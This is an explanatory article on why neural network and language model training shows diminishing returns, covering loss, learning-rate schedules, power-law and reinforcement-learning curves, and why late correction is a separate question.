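# Diminishing Returns in Neural Network Training and the Difficulty of Late Correction

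## What happens in a training step, and how is progress measured?

Neural network training shows diminishing returns. A network improves quickly at first, then by less with each further stretch of training. The pattern is most familiar today from large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. This idea is often paired with another, that behaviour a network has acquired over a long run is hard to correct afterwards. They are separate claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Understanding why requires knowing what a training step does and how progress is measured.

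### From text to probabilities

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In the textbook's example, the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers it uses to turn text into those probabilities through multiplication and addition. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

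The network's last layer produces a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so every probability is positive and they add up to 1. For example, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would not change the probabilities.

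With two options, a single score z is enough, and softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, given in lecture slides from the University of Illinois as p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Solving for z gives the logit, z = log(p/(1−p)), which is 0 when p = 0.5.

### The loss

Training aims to reduce a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, a model might have a loss of 0.82 if "all" follows "So long and thanks for" and 2.53 if "that" follows, because it gave "all" a higher probability. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model predicts real text better.

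| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Logit (two options) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

In the last two rows, the response's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999. A user would hardly notice the difference, and the loss barely changes, but the logit rises by 2.3, about as much as it does between 0.9 and 0.99. Training can therefore keep raising a response's logit long after the loss has nearly stopped falling.

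People usually care about accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but models aren't trained on it directly because it moves in jumps. A tiny change to one parameter almost never flips the top answer from wrong to right, so there is no slope to follow. Practitioners therefore use a smooth loss in place of accuracy and then, in the words of machine-learning notes from the University of Cambridge, "cross our fingers and hope to do well in evaluation". This choice seems less arbitrary for language models, because probabilities over next tokens are exactly what the model has to produce. But even then, the loss never quite matches what people care about.

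### One step, with numbers

In the simplest case, a model chooses between two tokens, and its only parameter is z, the logit of the correct token. z is currently 0, so the correct token has probability 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Here the only parameter is z, and the gradient is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct token. At p = 0.5, the gradient is −0.5, so raising z slightly lowers the loss by about half that amount. The optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, multiplies the gradient by a factor called the learning rate and subtracts the result from z. With a learning rate of 1, one training step raises z from 0 to 0.5, which raises p from 0.50 to 0.62 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47.

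In a real model, the logit depends on billions of parameters. Backpropagation works from the output back through the layers to find the gradient for each parameter, and the optimiser then changes all the parameters at once. Each step uses the average gradient over a batch of text rather than the gradient for a single token, so the effect of one example can partly cancel the effect of another.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually full account of such a run, since their institute, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data and intermediate checkpoints of its models along with the finished product. Their smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, used batches of 4 million tokens. It went through 5.93 trillion tokens in its main phase, which makes roughly one and a half million steps. The learning rate peaked at 0.0003. (That figure does not compare directly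 with the 1 in the toy example, because practical optimisers also rescale the gradients.)

### The learning rate changes during the run

Engineers rarely keep the learning rate constant. They raise it from near zero over a short warm-up (2,000 steps for Olmo 3) because a newly initialised network has large gradients that can destabilise the run. They then lower it, most often with a cosine schedule, in which the rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak to a low final value. *Olmo 3* used a version of this schedule. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes the purpose as making large updates early and smaller, steadier ones near the end. If the final value is a tenth of the peak, as planned for Olmo 3, a plain cosine schedule is still at 55% of the peak halfway through the decay.

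An alternative schedule holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a final phase. Wen (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, observes that the loss stays high throughout the constant phase and then drops sharply once the decay begins. Someone who looked only at the constant phase of the learning curve, the plot of loss against training steps, could easily conclude that the loss had little further to fall. Wen's proposed explanation compares the loss to a valley with a river along its floor. At a high learning rate, the parameters make good progress downstream but also bounce from one side of the valley to the other, which hides the progress. Lowering the rate lets them settle towards the river. This valley shape is a conjecture.

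### How long a run lasts

An epoch is one full pass over a fixed dataset. Olmo 3's main phase was planned as a single epoch, but the dataset could contain repeats because its makers sometimes included chosen documents more than once. Fine-tuning on a small dataset often takes several epochs.

Training runs are now much longer than they would be if developers used the least compute to reach a given loss. The usual reference point, known as Chinchilla after the model in the original study, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that recent production systems use hundreds to thousands. Dividing training tokens by parameters gives about 850 for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. Developers accept the small gains per step because longer training improves a small model, which costs less each time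 someone uses it.

### Reading progress

Besides tracking the loss on the training text, developers test a model on questions that were not in its training data and report its accuracy. The two measures don't always improve together, especially in small models. On hard mathematics, a small model may score no better than chance through most of its training, even while the probability it gives to correct answers rises. Ettinger and colleagues therefore judged their small trial models by bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. A flat accuracy curve may mean that the model is not improving, or that its improvement is not yet large enough to change its accuracy.

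### The stages of a language model

A chat model goes through several kinds of training. The longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model is knowledgeable but not very good at following requests. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The response was a plausible continuation of the text but didn't help the person asking.

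Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected documents, though the term has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes more specialised material, such as code, mathematics and instructions, with ordinary pretraining text. Olmo 3's midtraining stage used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, and was followed by a stage on long documents.

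Post-training comes next and shapes how the model responds to people. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of prompts with good responses attached. Developers often then train on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, so that the model also gets examples of what to avoid. Reinforcement learning usually comes last and uses a reward instead of an example response. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, post-training initially took about 9 days out of 56, and much of that time went to trying out settings and evaluating the results.

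Supervised fine-tuning differs from reinforcement learning in that its training data include the right answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as imitation of expert demonstrations. The loss is the same −log p as in pretraining, but it is computed only on the response tokens. The gradient pushes the model towards that response from the first step, even if the model would almost never have produced it.

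In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying a given one. A reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) defines the objective as the expected reward over responses sampled from the model, so training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Suppose the model gives the wanted answer once in a thousand attempts. A demonstration supplies that answer immediately, but a batch of sixteen attempts will miss it 98% of the time, leaving no correct answer to reward. This difference affects how fast each method can reverse a response that the model already gives with confidence.

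The reward also carries little information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) puts it at no more than one bit per sampled answer when the reward only distinguishes right from wrong. The paper argues that this can be an advantage, because a demonstration mixes useful information with incidental details of wording, and supervised training has to absorb both, while a reward isolates what affects success. Less information per answer need not make learning worse, provided that the model produces good answers often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

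### Two claims

Diminishing returns is the idea that another thousand steps late in a run lower the loss much less than a thousand steps on the same kind of data did near the start. The loss often follows something close to a power law. The idea that late correction is difficult means that once a model has learned a behaviour thoroughly, it is hard to change through later training.

Diminishing returns do not imply that late correction is difficult. A small gain late in training means that the loss on the current data has become nearly flat around the current parameters. Correction uses different data or a different reward, so it follows a different gradient. Once the toy model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, its loss is 0.01, and almost nothing is left to gain. If the other token then becomes the correct one, the loss jumps to 4.6 and the gradient becomes about 99 times as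 steep.

An example with one parameter cannot show whether late correction is hard in a large network. A large network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so a correction might damage something else, or it might work for the prompts in the correction data and fail for slightly different ones. Problems like these could make late correction hard, but they need separate evidence, because a flattening learning curve does not show that they occur.

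Real models can change a good deal late in training. The smaller Olmo 3 model scored 23.5 on Ettinger and colleagues' combined mathematics measure after pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens, and midtraining on another 100 billion tokens raised the score to 59.8. This gain is weaker evidence about correction than it may seem, because the midtraining data were rich in mathematics problems and the stage added a skill with little existing behavior to overcome, which is a different task from removing an established habit. Still, the next stage, which trained the model on long documents, lowered the mathematics score to 54.4, although it was not meant to.

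## What shape do learning curves take over a long run?

A typical learning curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, though it rarely becomes completely flat. Researchers usually describe this shape with a power law plus a constant:

L(t) = a + b t^(−c)

Here L(t) is the loss after t training steps, and a is the floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. For a single model, the floor has two parts. One is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited model size, data and training, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, several words can reasonably follow "So long and thanks for", so even a perfect model would sometimes give the actual next word a low probability. The other part is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The number b sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and the exponent c sets how quickly the loss falls toward the floor.

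For example, with a = 2, b = 10 and c = 1/3, the curve runs as follows:

| Step | Loss | Loss above the floor | Fall over the next 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 8,000 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.019 |
| 64,000 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.0013 |
| 512,000 | 2.125 | 0.125 | 0.00008 |

From each row to the next, the number of steps grows eightfold and the loss above the floor halves. The gain from a fixed number of steps shrinks much faster. A thousand steps at the top of the table lower the loss about 2,500 times as much as a thousand steps at the bottom, even though the run follows the same law throughout.

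On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor forms a straight line with slope −c, while the total loss forms a curve that flattens as it nears the floor. Some studies subtract a floor before measuring the slope and others don't, so their slopes can look very different even when the curves are similar.

### From separate runs to a single run

Researchers first established these laws by comparing separate runs. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, credits Hestness and colleagues (2017), Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) with showing that a network's loss on new data often falls as a power law in the amount of training data or the number of parameters. Kaplan's group studied language models. Hoffmann's group, in the Chinchilla study, reached a different conclusion about the best balance between model size and data. They named the learning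 rate, which they consistently lowered to a tenth of its peak, as an important difference between the studies.

A power law that holds across separate runs doesn't necessarily hold within a single run. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) points out that if training makes a single pass over the data with a fixed batch size, the number of steps is proportional to the amount of data, so a power law in one is also a power law in the other. But the learning rate is still high halfway through a long run, so the loss there is usually higher than at the end of a run half as long.

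*Daedalus-150M* (2026), a report on a small model for ordinary computer processors, describes an extreme case in which the loss changed so little that an observer thought the run had stalled. The learning rate stayed at its peak during this period, from about step 20,000 to step 68,461.

### The early slowdown

A single power law does not fit a whole run well. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained six language models with between 14 million and 472 million parameters, each for 262,144 steps of about half a million tokens. They also analysed the loss curves of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, older relatives of the Olmo 3 models. On logarithmic axes, each curve looked like two straight lines joined by a bend between steps 3,700 and 6,000. They call this bend loss deceleration.

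To measure it, they fitted a broken power law, a formula whose exponent changes partway through:

L(t) = a + b t^(−c₀) × (1 + (t/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The bend comes at step d, and f sets how gradual it is. When t is much smaller than d, the expression in brackets is close to 1, so the loss follows an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When t is much larger than d, the expression contributes a second power law with exponent c₁, so the total exponent is c₀ + c₁. In these runs c₁ is negative, which makes the curve shallower after the bend.

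After the bend, the formula reduces to three measurements: the loss at deceleration (L_d), the step at which it happens (t_d) and the slope afterwards (r_d). The loss at a later step T is then approximately

L(T) = L_d × (t_d/T)^(r_d)

This estimate typically came within 1% of the actual final loss.

| Model | Slope before | Loss at deceleration | Step | Slope after | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
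| 14M | 0.17 | 4.05 | 5,900 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 37M | 0.20 | 3.60 | 5,900 | 0.016 | 3.40 |
| 78M | 0.21 | 3.38 | 5,900 | 0.020 | 3.15 |
| 144M | 0.21 | 3.25 | 6,000 | 0.023 | 2.99 |
| 285M | 0.22 | 3.14 | 5,300 | 0.025 | 2.87 |
| 472M | 0.23 | 3.16 | 4,600 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.27 | 2.86 | 3,700 | 0.034 | 2.40 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.28 | 2.64 | 4,600 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

The slope determines how much more training is needed to reduce the loss by a given amount. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the loss by 2^(−r), where r is the slope. For OLMo-7B after the bend, r is 0.053, so doubling the steps cuts the loss by about 3.6%. A 10% cut requires (1/0.9)^(1/r) times as many steps, or about 7 times as many.

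For the 14-million-parameter model, r is 0.013. Doubling the steps cuts the loss by only 0.9%, and a 10% cut takes about 3,300 times as many steps. Before the bend, a 10% cut took less than twice as many steps.

Model size therefore makes a large difference to what long training can achieve. The 37-million-parameter model passed a loss of 3.60 soon after its bend. At its measured slope, the 14-million-parameter model would need roughly 50 million steps to reach that loss, about 200 times as many as it was trained for. Larger models mostly have a lower loss at the bend and a steeper slope after it. Much of the advantage at the bend appears very early. By step 32, the 37-million-parameter model's loss was already 0.76 lower than the 14-million-parameter model's, and at step 8,192 the gap was 0.45.

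Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to zero-sum learning, in which an update that lowers the loss on some examples raises it on others.

### How far to trust the slopes

The slopes depend on the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser as well as model size. The six smaller models trained at a constant learning rate after warm-up. When Mircea and colleagues repeated those runs with a cosine schedule, the later slope rose from 0.035 to 0.045 for the largest of the six and from 0.013 to 0.016 for the smallest. In a separate test on a 144-million-parameter model, the standard optimiser, AdamW, gave a bend at step 5,650 and a later slope of 0.043. A newer optimiser, Muon, gave a bend at step 1,569 and a later slope of 0.011, though that run also became unstable. The comparison with the OLMo models is looser still, because their losses come from training batches with more and longer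 texts.

A bigger limitation is that the fits set the floor, a, to zero. Real text has some irreducible loss, so the total loss cannot keep falling along a straight line forever. In the made-up curve at the start of this section, the loss above the floor always falls with an exponent of 1/3, but the slope of the total loss is only 0.037 at step 64,000, close to the value for OLMo-1B, and drops to 0.020 by step 512,000. If OLMo-7B's curve also flattens as it nears a floor, a further 10% cut in loss would take more than 7 times the steps.

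The floor probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown in the smallest models, since a power law with a floor bends gradually and their curves bend quite sharply. The fitted value of f, which is larger for a more gradual bend, is 0.20 for the 14-million-parameter model. It is 0.76 for both OLMo models, so a sudden break is a less natural description of their curves.

Several papers from 2026 do subtract a floor from the loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) examines Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. It fits a separate floor for each model and finds that the remaining loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. With the floors subtracted, the models' curves lie on top of one another. At this rate, doubling the training time removes about 21% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes eight times as long.

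*Universal One-third Time Scaling* argues that this exponent comes from combining softmax with the cross-entropy loss when the correct next token should have a probability close to 1. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds that a softmax in the middle of a network can have the same effect. Language models have many such softmaxes in their attention layers, which combine information from earlier tokens.

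The one-third law is consistent with the much smaller slopes in the table because it describes only the loss above the floor. However, it relies on an estimate of that floor, which nobody observes directly. A slightly different estimate would change the exponent, especially late in training, when little loss remains above the floor.

### Why developers train past the compute-optimal point

Developers train small models far past the Chinchilla reference point, even though each doubling of the steps improves them so little, because that reference point includes only the cost of training and not the cost of using the model afterwards.

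A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes about 2. Suppose a model with 14 billion parameters reaches a certain loss after 2 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion parameters needs 6 trillion tokens to reach the same loss. The smaller model takes 50% more compute to train, but half as much for every token it later processes. After about 6 trillion tokens of use, its total compute falls below the larger model's, and a popular assistant can process far more tokens than that. The smaller model also needs less memory, so it can run on cheaper hardware.

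The small gains also add up. OLMo-7B's loss fell 23%, from 2.64 at deceleration to 2.03 at the end, over nearly all of the run. Stopping at deceleration would have saved most of the compute but produced a much worse model.

This strategy still has a limit. The later slope is shallower in smaller models, so beyond some point a small model would need an impractical amount of extra training to match a larger one. The 14-million-parameter model in the table had reached that point well before its run ended.

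### Reinforcement learning curves

Reinforcement learning produces a different curve, partly because developers measure its progress differently. They usually track the pass rate, the share of attempts that reach the right answer, which cannot exceed 1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how the pass rate grows with compute. They fitted this curve:

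R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then faster, and then levelling off. The slow start makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces.

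For the best recipe in a set of 16,000-hour runs, B was about 2. At that value, a model has made 50% of its eventual gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times. Each further doubling achieves about three quarters of the remaining gain. The curve levels off much more sharply than in pretraining, although the two are hard to compare because this curve plots pass rate and the pretraining curve plots loss.

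The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. Khatri and colleagues tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. The curve they fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the later results. The fitted ceiling was 0.645.

They also fitted an ordinary power law to the same run. Using the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, they got a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model could eventually solve every problem. When they left out everything before 5,000 hours, the estimate dropped to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times. The two formulas become practically identical at high compute, so the power law's error came from the early part of the run, where it has the wrong shape. Pretraining carries the same risk, since researchers there also have to estimate a limit that the run has not yet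 reached.

This ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A reinforcement learning curve that has flattened may therefore rise again under a different method, even with a model of the same size.

Not every run shows a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two separate runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics with some coding problems. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a simpler one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. Cheng and colleagues then continued training to step 350, nearly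 doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

Even the simpler curve has diminishing returns, because each doubling takes twice as many steps as the previous one. The mathematics run might also have levelled off with more training, but an extension of 150 steps is too short to tell.

### What a small fall in loss means for ability

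A 3.6% cut in OLMo-7B's final loss is a drop of about 0.07 per token. If every token improved equally, the probability of each correct token would rise by about 8% of its current value, which a user might never notice. But the same average drop could come from the model learning something quite specific that raised the probability of the correct token from 0.03 to 0.99 on just 2% of tokens.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks the loss on individual tokens and finds that they improve at very different times. Many separate bursts of learning average out to a smooth curve, so a slowly falling loss can hide sudden progress on particular tasks.

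It is difficult to predict a model's ability from its loss. The usual method fits a simple relationship between models' losses and their scores on a task, then extends it to models with a lower loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked this method against results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores variously fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or had no visible trend.

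Models may still have improved on the 61% of tasks outside the 39% figure, since a sudden jump is also an improvement. Some trends may also be missing because of how the experiment was set up. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of experiments. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but showed a clearer trend in the other, which covered a wider range. Scores on a commonsense reasoning test followed a clean trend in one set and an irregular one in the other.

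Even the text used to measure the loss can change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web datasets, RedPajama and C4, on a conversational question-answering task. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code.

Most of that evidence compares different models, but a model's ability can also worsen within a single run while its loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on a task about names. After text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, its loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68, while its accuracy on the names fell below chance and then recovered.

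The measured effect of training also depends on how many attempts the model gets. After reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues' models often solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt than before, but fewer within 1,024 attempts. However, training on mathematics improved a 14-billion-parameter model on both measures in BoxNet, a planning task it had rarely solved. Its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Levi analyses a simplified linear model in which more training data makes each additional attempt more useful, until the inherent difficulty of the hardest problems sets a limit. After that, more data still lowers the failure rate, but no longer makes it fall faster with extra attempts.

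Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which models with the same loss score about equally well on tasks, even when the models differ in size. Mircea and colleagues found an exception in the OLMo models. After its slowdown, OLMo-1B typically did better on tasks than OLMo-7B did at the same loss, which the larger model reached before or during its own slowdown. They suggest that the slow gains after the slowdown improve general ability more than equally large gains before it. The comparison involves only two models, though, and the smaller one had also trained on far more text by the time it reached the same loss.

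## Why does each further step gain less?

Researchers have several explanations for why learning curves flatten. Examples that a model has already solved add almost nothing to the gradient, and the patterns it still has to learn are rare. A change that helps with some examples hurts with others. Each step also relies on a small sample of text, so random errors in the gradient keep the loss above the level that smaller steps would reach. Most of these explanations can be true of the same run, but some are competing explanations for the power law.

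### Solved examples stop teaching

In the earlier example with two tokens, a training step raises the logit z of the correct token by r(1 − p), where r is the learning rate and p is the token's probability. At p = 0.5 the logit rises by half the learning rate, and at p = 0.99 by a hundredth of it. If the steps are small enough to treat training time t as continuous, the logit grows at the rate

dz/dt = r(1 − p)

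Since 1 − p equals 1/(1 + e^z), multiplying both sides by 1 + e^z and integrating from z = 0 gives

z + e^z = 1 + rt

With a learning rate of 1, rt is simply the number of steps.

| rt | Logit | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.99 | 0.0103 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |

Once e^z is much larger than z, the logit is roughly ln(rt). Each tenfold increase in training then adds about 2.3 to the logit and cuts the loss to about a tenth. The first 10 steps lower the loss by 0.59, the next 90 by 0.10 and the next 900 by 0.009. The loss's decline slows more than the logit's growth because, near p = 1, the logit moves less and each unit of movement also lowers the loss by less. At p = 0.99 the loss falls 2,500 times more slowly than at p = 0.5.

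The logit never settles at a final value, since a higher one always gives a slightly lower loss. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that this also happens in a much broader class of models, linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. If some choice of weights would classify every training example correctly, and training uses plain gradient descent with a small, fixed learning rate, then the weights grow without limit in proportion to ln t, and the loss falls as 1/t.

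Their main result is that training gradually turns the weights towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. This happens because an example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its score rises, so the examples closest to the boundary soon supply nearly all of the total gradient. The weights turn extremely slowly, and the error in their direction shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps. A classifier can therefore keep improving on new examples long after its training loss is close to zero. Its loss on new examples may rise at the same time, because larger weights increase the confidence of its remaining wrong predictions.

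The theorem doesn't carry over directly to language models. They aren't linear, they usually train with adaptive optimisers, and no set of weights could predict every token correctly, because the same words can have different continuations. Loss in the Pythia models also falls more slowly than predicted. If the loss above the floor fell as 1/t, doubling the training time would halve it, but halving it takes about eight times the training time.

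*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* offers an explanation, still based on solved examples, for the slower pace. Its toy model is a single layer followed by a softmax over 128 options, which learns to match the outputs of another layer with fixed weights. When the target probabilities were spread over many options, the loss fell quickly and roughly exponentially. When nearly all the probability was on one option, the loss followed a power law with an exponent close to 1/3, even though the data contained no power law.

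The paper derives the exponent with an expansion from statistical physics, but a simpler argument gives the same result. Suppose the model has already learned which option should win for each input, and training now mostly increases the overall scale of its logits, β. On most inputs one option is well ahead, so the loss vanishes quickly as β grows. What remains comes from inputs on which the top two options are nearly tied. A tie has to be closer than about 1/β to cause much loss, and the share of inputs with such a close tie is proportional to 1/β. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/β and its gradient to 1/β², which gives

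dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ t^(1/3) and the loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

Doubling β halves the loss but takes eight times as long. Soudry and colleagues study a finite set of examples, where no example is closer to a tie than some smallest gap. The loss therefore falls exponentially as the weights grow, so they find a much faster decrease over time, as 1/t.

Evidence from real language models supports only part of this account. Next-token probabilities seem concentrated enough for the account to apply. In Pythia, the spread of the logits also grew with an exponent close to 1/3 for a while, as the derivation requires. But then the spread stopped growing, while the loss kept falling at the same pace. The paper attributes the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights rather than their size. It reproduced this in the toy model by adding weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero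 and was also used in training Pythia. But it gives no derivation for that case, so the growth of the logits explains the early part of the power law better than the late part.

### What remains is rare

Another explanation is that some patterns in text are far more frequent than others. Common grammar appears in almost every sentence, while the name of a minor river appears once in many millions of words. The common patterns appear often enough for a model to learn them early, so later improvement depends on the rare ones.

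Suppose the k-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)), where s is positive, and the model needs to see each pattern a fixed number of times to learn it. After t steps it has seen pattern k a number of times proportional to t × k^(−(1+s)). Setting this equal to the required number shows how many patterns, n, it has learned:

n ∝ t^(1/(1+s))

The remaining loss comes from the patterns beyond n. Adding up their frequencies gives a total proportional to n^(−s), so

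remaining loss ∝ t^(−s/(1+s))

For example, if s is 0.5, training eight times as long teaches the model four times as many patterns and halves the remaining loss. Progress slows because each new pattern takes longer to learn and improves fewer of the model's predictions.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) develops this argument and tests it on an artificial task. A small network was trained to compute whether the number of ones in three positions of a 100-bit string was odd or even. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three positions, and extra bits at the start of the string indicated which version applied. With s set to 0.4, the most common version made up about a third of each batch of 20,000 examples, while the rarest appeared about once.

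The network learned each version quite suddenly and roughly in order of frequency. The average loss over all 500 versions fell smoothly, in line with the predicted exponent of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. The experiment shows that the mechanism works when the data have the right structure, but it can't show that language has that structure.

Michaud and colleagues therefore measured the losses of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but they contributed little to the average loss. Most of the average came from tokens with a loss of roughly 5 to 10 bits, which means the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. So the model has little left to learn from a typical token. It is hard to know how much of the remaining loss further training could remove, since a token can have a high loss because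 the model hasn't learned the relevant pattern or because the text doesn't provide enough information to predict it.

The results are also less clear-cut for real tokens than for the artificial task. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting a typical token depends on several patterns at once.

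The theory also predicts that if a model's size limits how many patterns it can learn, the loss should fall as a power of model size with exponent s, and as a power of training steps with the smaller exponent s/(1+s). Kaplan's group measured an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which implies 0.071 for training steps, but they measured 0.095 for the amount of data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps in this way.

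The paper suggests that adaptive optimisers may be responsible. These enlarge small gradients, so a rare pattern need not take proportionally longer to learn once the network has learned the common ones. In the paper's alternative model, each new pattern takes about as long as the one before, and the exponent for training equals the exponent for model size. Returns still diminish, because later patterns improve fewer predictions. The paper doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling.

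### Slow directions

The same idea applies even when nothing is learned suddenly. Near a minimum, a smooth loss is shaped like a bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. If λ is the curvature in one direction, that direction's contribution to the loss shrinks as e^(−2λrt). If two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, then by the time rt reaches 5, training has removed more than 99.99% of the loss in the steep direction but under 10% in the flat one. A higher learning rate would speed up the flat direction, but beyond a certain point each step in the steep direction would overshoot by more than the last.

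Loss in any single direction falls exponentially, but total loss can follow a slower power law when a model has a huge number of directions with widely different curvatures. The loss in steep directions falls first, leaving flatter directions where it falls more slowly. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a bowl-shaped loss. The exponent depends on how common the flat directions are and how far the model starts from the minimum in each.

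In a linear model with a squared-error loss, a rare pattern corresponds to a flat direction of the loss. A feature that appears in 1% of examples affects the gradient for its weight only in those examples, so the average gradient is small. The same frequencies as before give the same exponent, s/(1+s). Levi finds a similar limit on what a linear model can learn from a given amount of data. When there are fewer examples than parameters, the error depends on how quickly more data reveals the directions in which the inputs vary least.

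### Improvements cancel out

A training step can change the model's predictions a lot but barely change the average loss. Suppose the losses on four tokens change by −0.5, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.3. The average size of the changes is 0.375, but the average loss falls by only 0.025, because the increases on the last two tokens cancel most of the decreases on the first two.

Mircea and colleagues measure this zero-sum learning with the formula

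D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the |changes|

D is 0 when every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 when the changes cancel completely. In the example it is 0.93. If M is the average size of a token's change, ignoring its sign, the average loss changes by

M × (1 − D)

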